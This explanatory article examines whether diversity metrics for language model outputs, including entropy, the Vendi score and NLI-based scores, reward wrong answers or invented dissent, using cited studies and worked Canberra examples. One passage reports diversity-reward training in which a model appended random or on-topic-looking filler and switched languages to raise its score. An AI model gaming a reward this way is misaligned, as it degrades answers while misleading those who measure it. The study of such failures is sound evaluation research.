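# Do diversity metrics for AI outputs reward manufactured disagreement?

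## What the charge against diversity metrics says

A diversity metric is a number meant to measure how varied a set of outputs, views or participants is. Researchers use such metrics to compare large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), to check whether a training method has narrowed a model's answers, and sometimes as a target in training. Most of this work stems from a worry that the models give very many people much the same answers. The charge against the metrics is that some of them rise when a model adds dissent to a question that has a correct answer or a real consensus, so that a model can improve its score by giving worse answers.

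### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Because the draw is random, the model can give different answers to the same question.

Temperature (T) is a setting that changes the probabilities of tokens before one is drawn. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability. Even at T = 1, the long tail of very unlikely tokens can spoil a text, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes, so researchers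 often remove those tokens before drawing.

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, puts 90% on Canberra, 8% on Sydney and 2% on Melbourne. At temperature 2 these become roughly 69%, 21% and 10%, and at 0.5 Canberra has over 99%. The ranking stays the same, and the higher temperature adds no knowledge of Australia. It only moves probability from Canberra to the other cities. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same trade-off in programming tasks, where a high temperature explores more of the possible solutions but also yields more answers that are completely wrong.

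Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that for a single choice, raising the temperature raises entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. They warn that this may not hold for whole texts, because a higher temperature at the first word can push the model towards an opening that leaves few ways to continue. Users also can't always change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error to any request with a non-default temperature, so users who want more varied answers from those models must ask for them in the prompt.

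### Three places to measure

A researcher can ask one model fifty times whether a city should close more streets to cars, then compare the answers. She can also count the positions in a single answer, or compare answers from several models or from the participants in a debate.

Diversity can be measured within a response, across repeated samples from one model, or across several models, and the results can differ. A model that returns the same balanced essay every time has a good deal of diversity within each response but none across samples. Five models that each repeat a different slogan are diverse as a group, but a user who sticks to one of them will see no variety. A claim that a system is "diverse" therefore means little unless it specifies the level at which diversity was measured.

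### Why researchers want more diversity

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, picked 100 of them, and drew 50 answers to each from 25 leading models at temperature 1.0. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and averaged the similarity of all pairs. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way, and answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

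Homogenisation is the narrowing of outputs to a few similar answers, within one model or across models. When a model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity between its answers passed 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, produced the same one word for word. Jiang and colleagues call this effect an artificial hivemind and fear that people who read such answers day after day will come to think alike.

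Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated queries make too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. Using the original data, they looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8, depending on how the ideas are sorted. The original same-prompt pairs exceed it two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but a smaller one. They also note that nobody had collected human answers to the same queries.

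*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes human answers, though to other prompts. It has 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three replies from volunteers. Answers resampled from one model had a mean similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. It is fairer to compare different people with different models, whose answers had a mean similarity of 0.750, still well above the human figure.

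Another way to avoid the objection is to measure diversity without embeddings. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for single words ("Name a tree") and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the answers to that prompt. In 28 of 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of answers, and in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. By contrast, Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programming contest entries from the period when AI assistants spread and found that the code had grown more alike in its literal wording but showed no sign of convergence in approach. Overall, the evidence for homogenisation in open-ended answers looks solid, but its size and the extent to which it affects ideas as well as wording are unsettled.

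All of the model studies, though, used prompts with many good answers. When a prompt asks for a tree, for example, any of hundreds will do. Jiang and colleagues set aside 8,817 closed-ended queries, so their case for more variety applies only to the queries they kept.

A second reason for wanting diversity is that people disagree about politics and morals, and a model that always gives one side's answer serves the others badly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. Under Overton pluralism, its response presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from a stated perspective when asked to. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a given human population does.

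The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with car-free streets. Suppose half of a city's residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are. An Overton-pluralistic response sets out all three positions. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, answers according to that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked many times, gives the three answers about 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

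### The argument

Disagreement in an AI output is manufactured when it appears because someone prompted for or rewarded variety, and neither the evidence nor any relevant difference in values supports it. The charge that diversity metrics encourage manufactured disagreement rests on four premises.

1. Some diversity metrics depend on the outputs alone.
2. Some questions call for a concentrated answer.
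3. On those questions, such metrics rise when a model adds wrong or unsupported answers.
4. Systems that developers select or train on the score will supply such answers.

Premise 1 is true by construction for the similarity average in the hivemind study, which reduces fifty embeddings to one number without referring to the world at any step. Other metrics take a second input, such as a survey of a population or a list of reasonable views. Premise 1 does not cover those metrics, but they may still reward manufactured disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani warn that if an evaluator checks only how many of the listed views appear, a system can look more pluralistic simply by producing more views, including unsupported ones.

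Few people would deny premise 2 in the easy cases. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight kinds by the variation a user would find meaningful, which they call functional diversity. Answers to a question with one verifiable answer should not vary, while solutions to a mathematics problem may use different methods but should reach the same result. They add that a model which naively tries to be less homogeneous could misrepresent historical events. It is harder to decide which questions are closed, because people who reject the consensus on a question will also deny that it is closed.

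Premise 3 is largely arithmetic. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" ten times out of ten, entropy is zero, and only a different city can raise it. (A metric built on embeddings would also rise if the model merely reworded "Canberra".) But the premise holds only if the model is mostly right to begin with. If it answers "Sydney" nine times in ten, answering "Canberra" a few more times will also raise entropy, because entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread, regardless of which is correct.

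The same thing happens in practice. Davey and colleagues found that very small models looked impressively diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when they read the outputs, they found incoherent strings of characters. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) reports that incorrect chains of reasoning account for much of the diversity measured in reasoning models, especially in base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), a base model scored as more diverse than its tuned versions at writing code, although far more of its output was poor or invalid. These cases involve error and noise rather than invented controversy.

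The remaining premise, premise 4, is a prediction about behaviour, and its clearest support comes from training experiments in mathematics. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers scaled the diversity reward by how closely a response resembled the prompt, the model wrote random text that was superficially on topic. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a reward for unusual word sequences led a model to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, and it became less accurate than a model trained the same way without that reward.

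Prompting can raise a score in a similar way. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors to ask for something original or startling. The embedding metrics rose, sometimes steeply, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of responses. The number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of responses that a labelling model could not assign to any idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

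Still, "will supply" is too strong. The random text disappeared from the first of the two mathematics experiments when a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers, judged the entire response and not just its last line. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has a comparable safeguard, giving the diversity reward only to responses above a quality threshold. Padding is also different from dissent, and no model in these experiments took a false position on a public question to score better. It is reasonable to infer that one could, since a fluent, on-topic paragraph of dissent would pass checks that gibberish fails.

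### Five test questions

Whether a given metric has the fault depends on the question put to the model, and five questions cover most of the ground.

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one correct answer. Any variation beyond wording is an error, so a sound metric should give no credit for it.

Large studies have found no causal link between childhood vaccines and autism, and the expert consensus is that vaccines do not cause it, yet part of the public believes they do. Metrics based on evidence would therefore score answers to this question differently from metrics based on public opinion. To match the public's answers exactly, a model would have to claim that vaccines cause autism as often as people believe it.

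Residents who agree on every fact about traffic and air quality can still disagree about whether a city should close more streets to cars, because they weigh shop access, quiet and convenience differently. It is a fault if an AI always gives the same answer to this question, and a diversity metric that didn't detect the missing positions would be useless.

*To which state does Western Sahara belong?* Morocco controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front claims it for an independent Sahrawi state. Governments and lawyers disagree about fact and law as well as preferences. A one-word answer would mislead, and so would a list of claimants padded with states that claim nothing.

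Suppose a user asks a model to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The theorem is undisputed, but it has many proofs. Euclid multiplied any finite list of primes together and added one, which gives a number that no prime on the list divides. Euler showed that the reciprocals of the primes add up to an infinite sum, which would be impossible if there were finitely many primes. Sorensen and colleagues list proof writing among the settings where one might want several approaches, and a model that offers both proofs gives its user something useful. But adding a flawed third proof could raise a similarity-based score just as much as adding a valid one.

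## How entropy and spread are measured

Many diversity metrics start by sorting answers into categories, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. After comparing ecology, economics and other fields, Stirling proposed in 2007 that diversity has three components. Variety is the number of categories, so ten answers that name five cities have more variety than ten that name two. Balance is how evenly the answers fall into the categories, so a 5–5 split between two cities has more balance than a 9–1 split. Disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. If the question is how many streets to close to cars, "close every street" and "close none" have more disparity than "close ten" and "close twelve".

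Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, used this scheme to sort diversity measures. They collected 308 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, that were published from 2019 to mid-2024 and had "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Of the 269 relevant papers, 188 quantify diversity. They use about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and roughly half of the measures don't fit the three components.

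The most common approach, used in 78 papers, is to count categories. Another 52 papers average the distances between pairs of items, and 43 divide the number of distinct words or phrases by the length of the text. Entropy or a closely related measure appears in 21 papers, and three use measures of balance alone. Many of these papers measure training data, where counting languages or genres raises no question of truth. For generated text, researchers mostly use word ratios and average distances. They compared the measured set with a reference set in only a little over 20 cases across all the papers, so the charge's first premise, that some metrics depend on the outputs alone, describes normal practice.

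### Entropy and the effective number of answers

Shannon entropy combines variety and balance. If pᵢ is the share of answers in category i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where the sum runs over all categories. The quantity −ln pᵢ is the surprise of seeing answer i: zero for an answer that always comes up, and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

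Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times, and it answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once. Canberra contributes 0.9 × 0.105, or 0.095, and Sydney contributes 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.230. The entropy is 0.325 nats, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the one wrong answer. If the model gives each answer five times, the entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers. For K answers, the maximum is ln K, which occurs when the model gives each answer equally often.

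Nats are hard to interpret, so ecologists take the exponential of the entropy and call it the effective number of species. For answers, it is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. The effective number is 1.38 for the nine–one split and 2 for the five–five split. Doubling the number of equally common answers doubles the effective number, but doesn't double the entropy.

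Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, chose the effective number for that reason to measure the variety of factual claims in the output of 27 models. They gave each model 200 prompts on each of 155 topics and used a language model to split the responses into single claims. Two claims went into the same category if each followed from the other. Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so the researchers also cut the samples down to the same estimated completeness before comparing them. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results.

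Wright and colleagues also found that small models produced more diverse claims than large ones. They hypothesise that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. But small models may also make more false claims, and a false claim that appears nowhere else forms a new category and raises the score. The effective number can't distinguish between these explanations. They acknowledge as a limitation that diversity should be considered together with factuality and relevance.

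### Swapped labels and added noise

The formula for entropy uses only the share of responses that give each answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia. If it says "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once, the entropy is 0.325 nats. If it says "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once, the entropy is the same, although accuracy is 10% instead of 90%. With any number of answers, swapping the shares among them leaves the entropy unchanged. So nobody can work out from the entropy which answer is right, or whether the model usually gives it. Taking the exponential of the entropy or rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because both results are calculated from the entropy.

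Entropy is also concave, which means that the entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. For two distributions p and u, mixed in proportions 1 − ε and ε,

H((1 − ε)p + εu) ≥ (1 − ε)H(p) + εH(u)

Let p be the distribution of the model's answers and u be uniform noise, which picks each of the K possible answers with equal probability. The noise has the maximum entropy, ln K, so H(u) is at least H(p), and the right-hand side can't fall below H(p). Mixing in uniform noise therefore never lowers the entropy, and raises it unless the answers were already uniform.

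Suppose the model that says "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% has one in ten of its answers replaced by a random pick from ten cities, including those two. Canberra falls to 82%, Sydney stays at 10%, and each of the eight other cities gets 1%. The random picks add no knowledge or point of view, but they raise the effective number from 1.38 to 2.14 and lower accuracy by eight percentage points.

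Spread measures, which use distances between outputs, do not come with that guarantee. If half the answers lie at each of two distant extremes, noise that lands between them can lower the average distance between answers. In most other respects, spread measures have the same problem.

### Distinct words, average distance and the Vendi score

The simplest measures of generated text count words. One of them, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. Estève and colleagues treat distinct-n separately from the three components because a text with more different n-grams can still score lower if it is also longer.

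Distinct-n depends on wording alone, so it can score two sentences that agree as more diverse than two that contradict each other. The contradictory pair "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism" has five distinct words out of eight, for a distinct-1 score of 0.625. The pair "Vaccines do not cause autism" and "Immunisation is not behind autism" has eight distinct words out of ten and scores 0.8, although the two sentences agree.

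Embeddings are supposed to get closer to meaning. Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of outputs:

D = (2 / n(n − 1)) Σ d(i, j)

where n is the number of outputs, the sum runs over every pair once, and d is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity, the score that the hivemind study averaged. Estève and colleagues class it as a pure measure of disparity, with every output as its own category.

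Peter, Simperl and Devlin (*Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026) used this measure to compare the climate solutions that models suggest before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Base models produce more irrelevant text, which would have inflated their scores, so the researchers had another model extract keywords about climate solutions and measured the distances between those. This removes off-topic text, but useless solutions still count as much as useful ones. The researchers judged the merit of the solutions separately, by comparing them with the research literature.

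Another weakness of average distance is that it rises less each time the number of kinds of answer doubles. If a large sample contains k equally common kinds with no similarity between them, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Friedman and Dieng (2022) pointed this out in *The Vendi Score* and proposed a measure that doubles whenever the number of kinds does.

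The Vendi score extends the effective number to outputs that nobody has sorted into categories. First, write the similarity of every pair of outputs into an n × n table, with ones on the diagonal, and divide the table by n. Then compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which show how the sample divides among independent directions of variation. They are never negative and they add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

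Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.9, they are 0.95 and 0.05, and the Vendi score is about 1.22. If s is 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. Friedman and Dieng treat 90 copies of one item and 10 of another as two items with weights 0.9 and 0.1. When the two have nothing in common, the score is 1.38, the same as the effective number in the Canberra case. The score depends on variety, balance and disparity together, a combination that Estève and colleagues found in none of the papers they surveyed.

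The following table shows all these measures for sets of ten one-word answers, assuming the embeddings of any two different cities have a similarity of 0.5.

| Ten answers | Correct | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | Distinct-1 | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 Canberra, 1 Sydney | 9 | 0.325 | 1.38 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
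| 5 Canberra, 5 Sydney | 5 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| 1 Canberra, 9 Sydney | 1 | 0.325 | 1.38 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Canberra and 9 other cities | 1 | 2.303 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 5.35 |

Every measure gives its lowest score to the only set without an error and its highest to a set with nine errors. The second and fourth rows differ only in accuracy. With three or more cities, swapping labels could change the last two columns, since Melbourne's embedding may be closer to Sydney's than to Canberra's. That change would depend only on the similarities, regardless of whether the answers are true.

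Researchers disagree about which measure is best. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, increasing variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two steady. No measure responded to only one component. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the true ordering dropped by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers advise against using mean pairwise distance and recommend graph entropy, which treats the outputs as a network, followed by the Vendi score. Results also depended on the embedding model, since mean pairwise distance tracked balance poorly with one model and well with another.

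But measures do well on this benchmark if they rise reliably when someone adds a category, and a false answer is an added category. A measure that does better on the benchmark therefore doesn't do better on the question of Australia's capital. If anything, a more sensitive measure of diversity rises more consistently when a false answer is added.

### Contradiction and rewording

Spread measures can respond weakly to dissent because embeddings usually place a claim and its denial close together, despite their opposite meanings. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models put the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. For the model gte-base-en-v1.5, the similarity was 0.94 with the negation and 0.82 with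 the paraphrase. These similarities give a Vendi score of 1.14 for the sentence and its negation, and 1.35 for the sentence and its paraphrase.

Other tests had similar results. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical long sentences about grant funding raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that, for every model tested, sentences paired with their negations or with antonyms had higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. The sample was too small for a test of significance.

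Cao's larger comparison found a less extreme result. In 77% of the pairs that human raters had judged almost equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was. In pairs rated one step lower, which mostly agreed but differed in some detail, the negation was closer 52% of the time. So negating a sentence moves its embedding about as far as modestly changing its content does.

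This partly weakens the claim that spread measures reward manufactured disagreement. A model can't raise its score much by adding the word "not", but it can raise it more by restating the same view in new vocabulary or bringing in a new subject. An invented controversy would still raise the score if the dissenting answer introduced its own topics, such as parental rights or drug company profits in an answer about vaccines. The same measures also miss real disagreement. If two residents wanted opposite things for the same street and said so in similar words, their answers would add little to the measured spread.

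Some researchers have concluded that contradiction needs its own score. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) presents one for finding passages in a large collection that contradict a given statement. On a benchmark that Banerjee and Usbeck built from Wikipedia revisions, it ranked contradictions above misleading alternatives three times as often as the current method. However, their analysis showed that it relied on something like a fingerprint of the numbers in each sentence.

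*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) introduced a diversity metric that does detect contradiction. A classifier compares every pair of responses in both directions and decides whether one contradicts the other, follows from it, or does neither. The metric adds one point for each contradiction, subtracts one for each entailment, and counts neutral pairs as zero. The score also correlates with human ratings of diversity.

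Suppose five responses all state, in different words, that vaccines do not cause autism. If the classifier gets every pair right, there are 20 entailments and the score is −20. If one response instead claims that vaccines do cause autism, there are 8 contradictions and 12 entailments, for a score of −4. With two such responses, the score is +4. This metric directly adds points for the false claim, which would have had less effect on a metric based on embeddings.

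Stasaski and Hearst built the metric for small talk, where opposite replies can be equally good. One of their examples is a conversation about hating hand-me-downs as a child. They also used the metric during generation, discarding the lowest-scoring response and drawing another until the set reached a target, such as ten contradictions. On average, this raised the score by 137% compared with ordinary sampling. Applied to the vaccine question, the same procedure would keep drawing responses until enough of them denied the evidence.

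### When a split vote gets full marks

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, used entropy to measure diversity of opinion. They showed models statements about social norms, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret", with two ways to agree and two to disagree. Each prompting method produced three answers per statement. The researchers calculated the entropy of the split between agreement and disagreement, then divided it by the highest value possible with three answers. A score of 1, they write, means "the greatest possible diversity", and 0 means none.

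Three answers to a yes-or-no question can only be unanimous or split two to one. Unanimity has an entropy of 0. A two-to-one split has an entropy of about 0.637 nats, which is the maximum, so it scores 1. The average score over many statements is therefore the share of statements on which the model's answers split. For GPT-4o, this average was 0.076 (about 8% of statements) with ordinary English prompts and 0.247 (about 25%) when the researchers put the question in English, Chinese and Japanese and gave the model a matching persona each time.

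Wang and colleagues used only statements that between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed with, so there was real disagreement for the models to reflect. They also checked that multilingual prompting did little harm to accuracy on school mathematics. Two of the three models they report lost around 5%, and the third lost almost nothing. They concede that more diversity isn't always good, since people may not want a model to express diverse opinions on whether murder is okay.

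The scale itself includes none of these precautions. On the murder question, a model gets full marks only if at least one of its three answers differs from the other two, and it gets zero if it condemns murder every time. Two answers in favour of murder and one against would also earn full marks.

Human disagreement suggests what a reasonable score would be. Three people drawn at random from an evenly divided public will all agree a quarter of the time, so their average score is 0.75. The average is 0.56 for a public split 75 to 25, and 0.03 for one in which 99% agree. A model that scored 1 on every statement would split more reliably than groups of people drawn this way, even on the most divisive questions. On a question with 99% agreement, a model could score well above the human average of 0.03 only by expressing dissent that few people share.

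### Entropy as a description

Entropy can be defended as a purely descriptive measure. If a model answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once, an effective number of 1.38 correctly summarises the spread of answers, just as a count of species in a forest is correct even if some of them are pests. High entropy on a factual question can also be a useful warning of model uncertainty. On this view, the only mistake is to treat a higher number as a better one.

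Several of the people who use these metrics say that more diversity is not always better. Friedman and Dieng say that the Vendi score should be used alongside a measure of quality, because it doesn't compare the sample with anything outside it. Peter and colleagues write that homogenisation is not a problem in itself, since post-training should make outputs more accurate and less toxic, which may leave fewer likely answers. Estève and colleagues cite work arguing that factual questions call for low diversity and stories for high diversity, and repeat the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar's warning against "blanket endorsement" of diversity.

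The defence is right about the formulas, but not about how people mostly use them. Estève and colleagues found that a large majority of the papers that quantify diversity endorse it without giving a reason. A paper that ranks methods by their diversity scores, or a developer who trains on those scores, already treats higher as better. Wang and colleagues kept that assumption reasonable by using human data, which the entropy formula doesn't include, to decide in advance which statements were open to disagreement.

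*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) extends the Vendi score by giving each item a quality score. Whether this removes the reward for wrong answers depends on how quality and diversity are combined. Suppose an evaluator asks for Australia's capital ten times and multiplies the effective number of answers by the share that are correct. Ten answers of Canberra score 1, but nine Canberras and one Sydney score 0.9 × 1.38, or about 1.25, and four Canberras and six different wrong cities score 2.30. Each error lowers the score less than the added variety raises it, so a system selected on the product would still score higher by getting the capital wrong some of the time. To remove that incentive, the evaluator has to discard the wrong answers before counting the differences among the rest.

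## Counting only differences between valid answers

To count only differences between valid answers, an evaluator must first decide which answers are valid and which part of an answer may vary. Two proofs, for example, can differ in method but not in conclusion. Several research groups have built metrics around one or both of these decisions.

### What should vary in each kind of task

Jain and colleagues address the first decision by defining functional diversity separately for each of their eight kinds of task. What should stay the same depends largely on how much of the answer an evaluator can check.

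| Kind of task | Example | What should differ | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing except wording | The answer |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The country | Its being correct |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | The number | The range, one to six |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | The result, nine |
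| Problem or design with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution or strategy | The requirements |
| Encyclopaedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | Support from credible references |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Theme, tone, structure and so on | Its being a riddle |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or suggestion | Its relevance to the request |

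A second language model judges the model's responses two at a time, using the definition for that kind of task to decide whether a user who had seen one would find the other redundant. The score is the number of groups of equivalent responses. If three of five responses prove the infinitude of primes by Euclid's method and two by Euler's, the score is two, however much the wording varies. For a question with one correct answer, the ideal score is one, so an extra answer counts against the model.

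### The test against human judgement

Jain and colleagues checked this scheme with 22 annotators and 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses, 15 for each kind of task. They left out problems with one solution because several annotators couldn't follow the mathematics. Half of the annotators decided whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different. The other half also saw the taxonomy's definition for that kind of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that the definitions mostly match what people already consider a meaningful difference.

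The next table compares three kinds of measure with the verdicts of the annotators who had not seen the definitions. A correlation of 1 means the measure ranked the pairs in the same order as the annotators, and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | All pairs | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Judges guided by the taxonomy | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 |

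Embedding distance did well on creative writing and advice, with a correlation of 0.79 for each. It did worst on questions with one correct answer, probably because rewording an answer can move its embedding further than changing the answer does.

The guided judges' perfect score is weak evidence because it rests on 15 pairs from five prompts. A more serious limitation is that neither the annotators nor the judges had to say whether an answer was correct. One of the paper's examples of functionally different responses is a pair of answers, Apache Hadoop and Eclipse, to a question about what won the 2014 ACM Software System Award. Both are wrong, since the award went to the operating system Mach. A model that answered "Hadoop" five times would get the ideal score of one.

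The same gap lets errors raise the score on questions with many correct answers. If a model asked for a Spanish-speaking country outputs "Peru", then "Chile", then "Brazil", the judge would, under its instructions, count three different answers, although Brazilians speak Portuguese. Jain and colleagues measure accuracy and quality separately, so someone who reads only the diversity score will miss the error.

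### Coverage of the valid answers

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, put validity into the metric itself. They define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. If A is the set of valid answers to a question and A′ is the set of answers the model gave, the metric counts the answers that are in both:

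|A ∩ A′|

Coverage is this number as a share of A. A model is epistemically narrow if the number falls below a threshold. Kirsten and colleagues leave the threshold open because it depends on the question and on what the user wants. Under this definition, a model that always answers "Canberra" covers the whole valid set, and adding "Sydney" would not increase its coverage.

The researchers had ten models each write 100 responses to each of six prompts about physicists, such as "Write a short article about a well-known physicist". The 6,000 responses named 70 different people, about 6% of the 1,077 on Wikipedia's list of physicists. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its articles. The researchers also asked each model ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and they got only Euclid's proof. Wikipedia lists 12 proofs, and a historical survey documents at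 least 200.

Kirsten and colleagues would count this pattern as a fault even if every one of those proofs and articles were accurate. They argue mainly that people often use a model to understand something, and that understanding depends partly on comparing approaches. A student who only sees Euclid's proof misses techniques that would help with other problems. The harm can also be invisible in any single response. If every student in a class asks about a famous physicist and gets an essay on Einstein, no essay is wrong, but the class has learned about only one person. Kirsten and colleagues don't conclude that models should always maximise diversity, since users often need a standard or concise answer.

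The argument about understanding is convincing for proofs. The 6% figure is weaker evidence, because the prompts asked for someone well known and most people could not name fifty of the physicists on that list. A model that drew from it evenly would usually name someone who isn't well known. Hawking's appearance in all 100 articles is better evidence of narrowness. Users can also get alternatives by asking. Across all six professions in the study, ten separate requests produced an average of 2.9 different valid names, while one conversation in which the user kept asking for a different person produced 8.2. So the models can produce more valid names than they do by default, though a user has to suspect that there are more to ask for.

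Pushing the models harder for new answers led to errors. Over 100 rounds, the researchers gave each model a growing list of people it must not name again. Gemini 3 produced an average of 88 valid names per prompt. Qwen 2.5 produced only 26, and 71% of its names were invalid. For example, it listed Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. Entropy would have rewarded every new name, whereas coverage counts only the valid ones.

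This protection depends on how well validity is checked, and Kirsten and colleagues did not check it for proofs. They had GPT-5 sort the proofs by approach and told it to ignore whether they were mathematically correct. A flawed third proof of the infinitude of primes would have counted as a new approach if it carried its strategy through to the end.

### Matching the spread to the number of valid answers

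Coverage records whether a valid answer appears at all, but not how often. A model that names Einstein 99 times and Marie Curie once covers as much as one that names each of them 50 times. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use two numbers to capture the difference. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to the valid set V. Diversity is the effective number of valid answers divided by the number there could be:

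Diversity = exp(H(p̃)) / |V|

where p̃ is the distribution of the model's answers after the invalid ones have been removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one. For the capital of Australia, V has one member, so diversity is 1 as long as the model is ever right, and all the information is in the validity score.

Validity and diversity have to be read together, because a paper that reported only diversity could show an improvement when the model had made more errors. Suppose a model is asked ten times to name the capital of an Australian state, which has six valid answers. It says "Sydney" eight times, "Melbourne" once and "Perth" once. Validity is 1 and diversity is 0.32. If four of the "Sydney" answers were instead "Canberra", which is wrong because Canberra is not in a state, validity would drop to 0.6 but diversity would rise to 0.40. The errors would have replaced half of the "Sydney"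 answers, leaving the valid answers more evenly distributed.

A count of distinct valid answers avoids this, since it stays at three in both cases. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports this count, which it calls yield, for 22 tasks that have many possible answers and that a program can check. Instruction-tuned models gave valid outputs more than 70% of the time. But when the prompt included a few examples, 100 attempts produced fewer than 30 different valid outputs.

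Banayeeanzade and colleagues also explain why sampling settings rarely deliver high validity and high diversity together. Suppose that at some point in a text two next tokens are valid, they are the model's top two choices, and each token in the ranking has a tenth of the probability of the one above it. The valid tokens get 90% and 9%, so validity is 0.99. But the split between them is so uneven that diversity is only 0.68. After ten such choices in a row, validity is still about 0.90, while diversity has fallen to about 0.02. Raising the temperature would even out the two valid tokens, but it would also move probability to the invalid ones further down. The researchers prove that when probabilities fall off in this way, diversity is at most

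exp(−m · c(ε))

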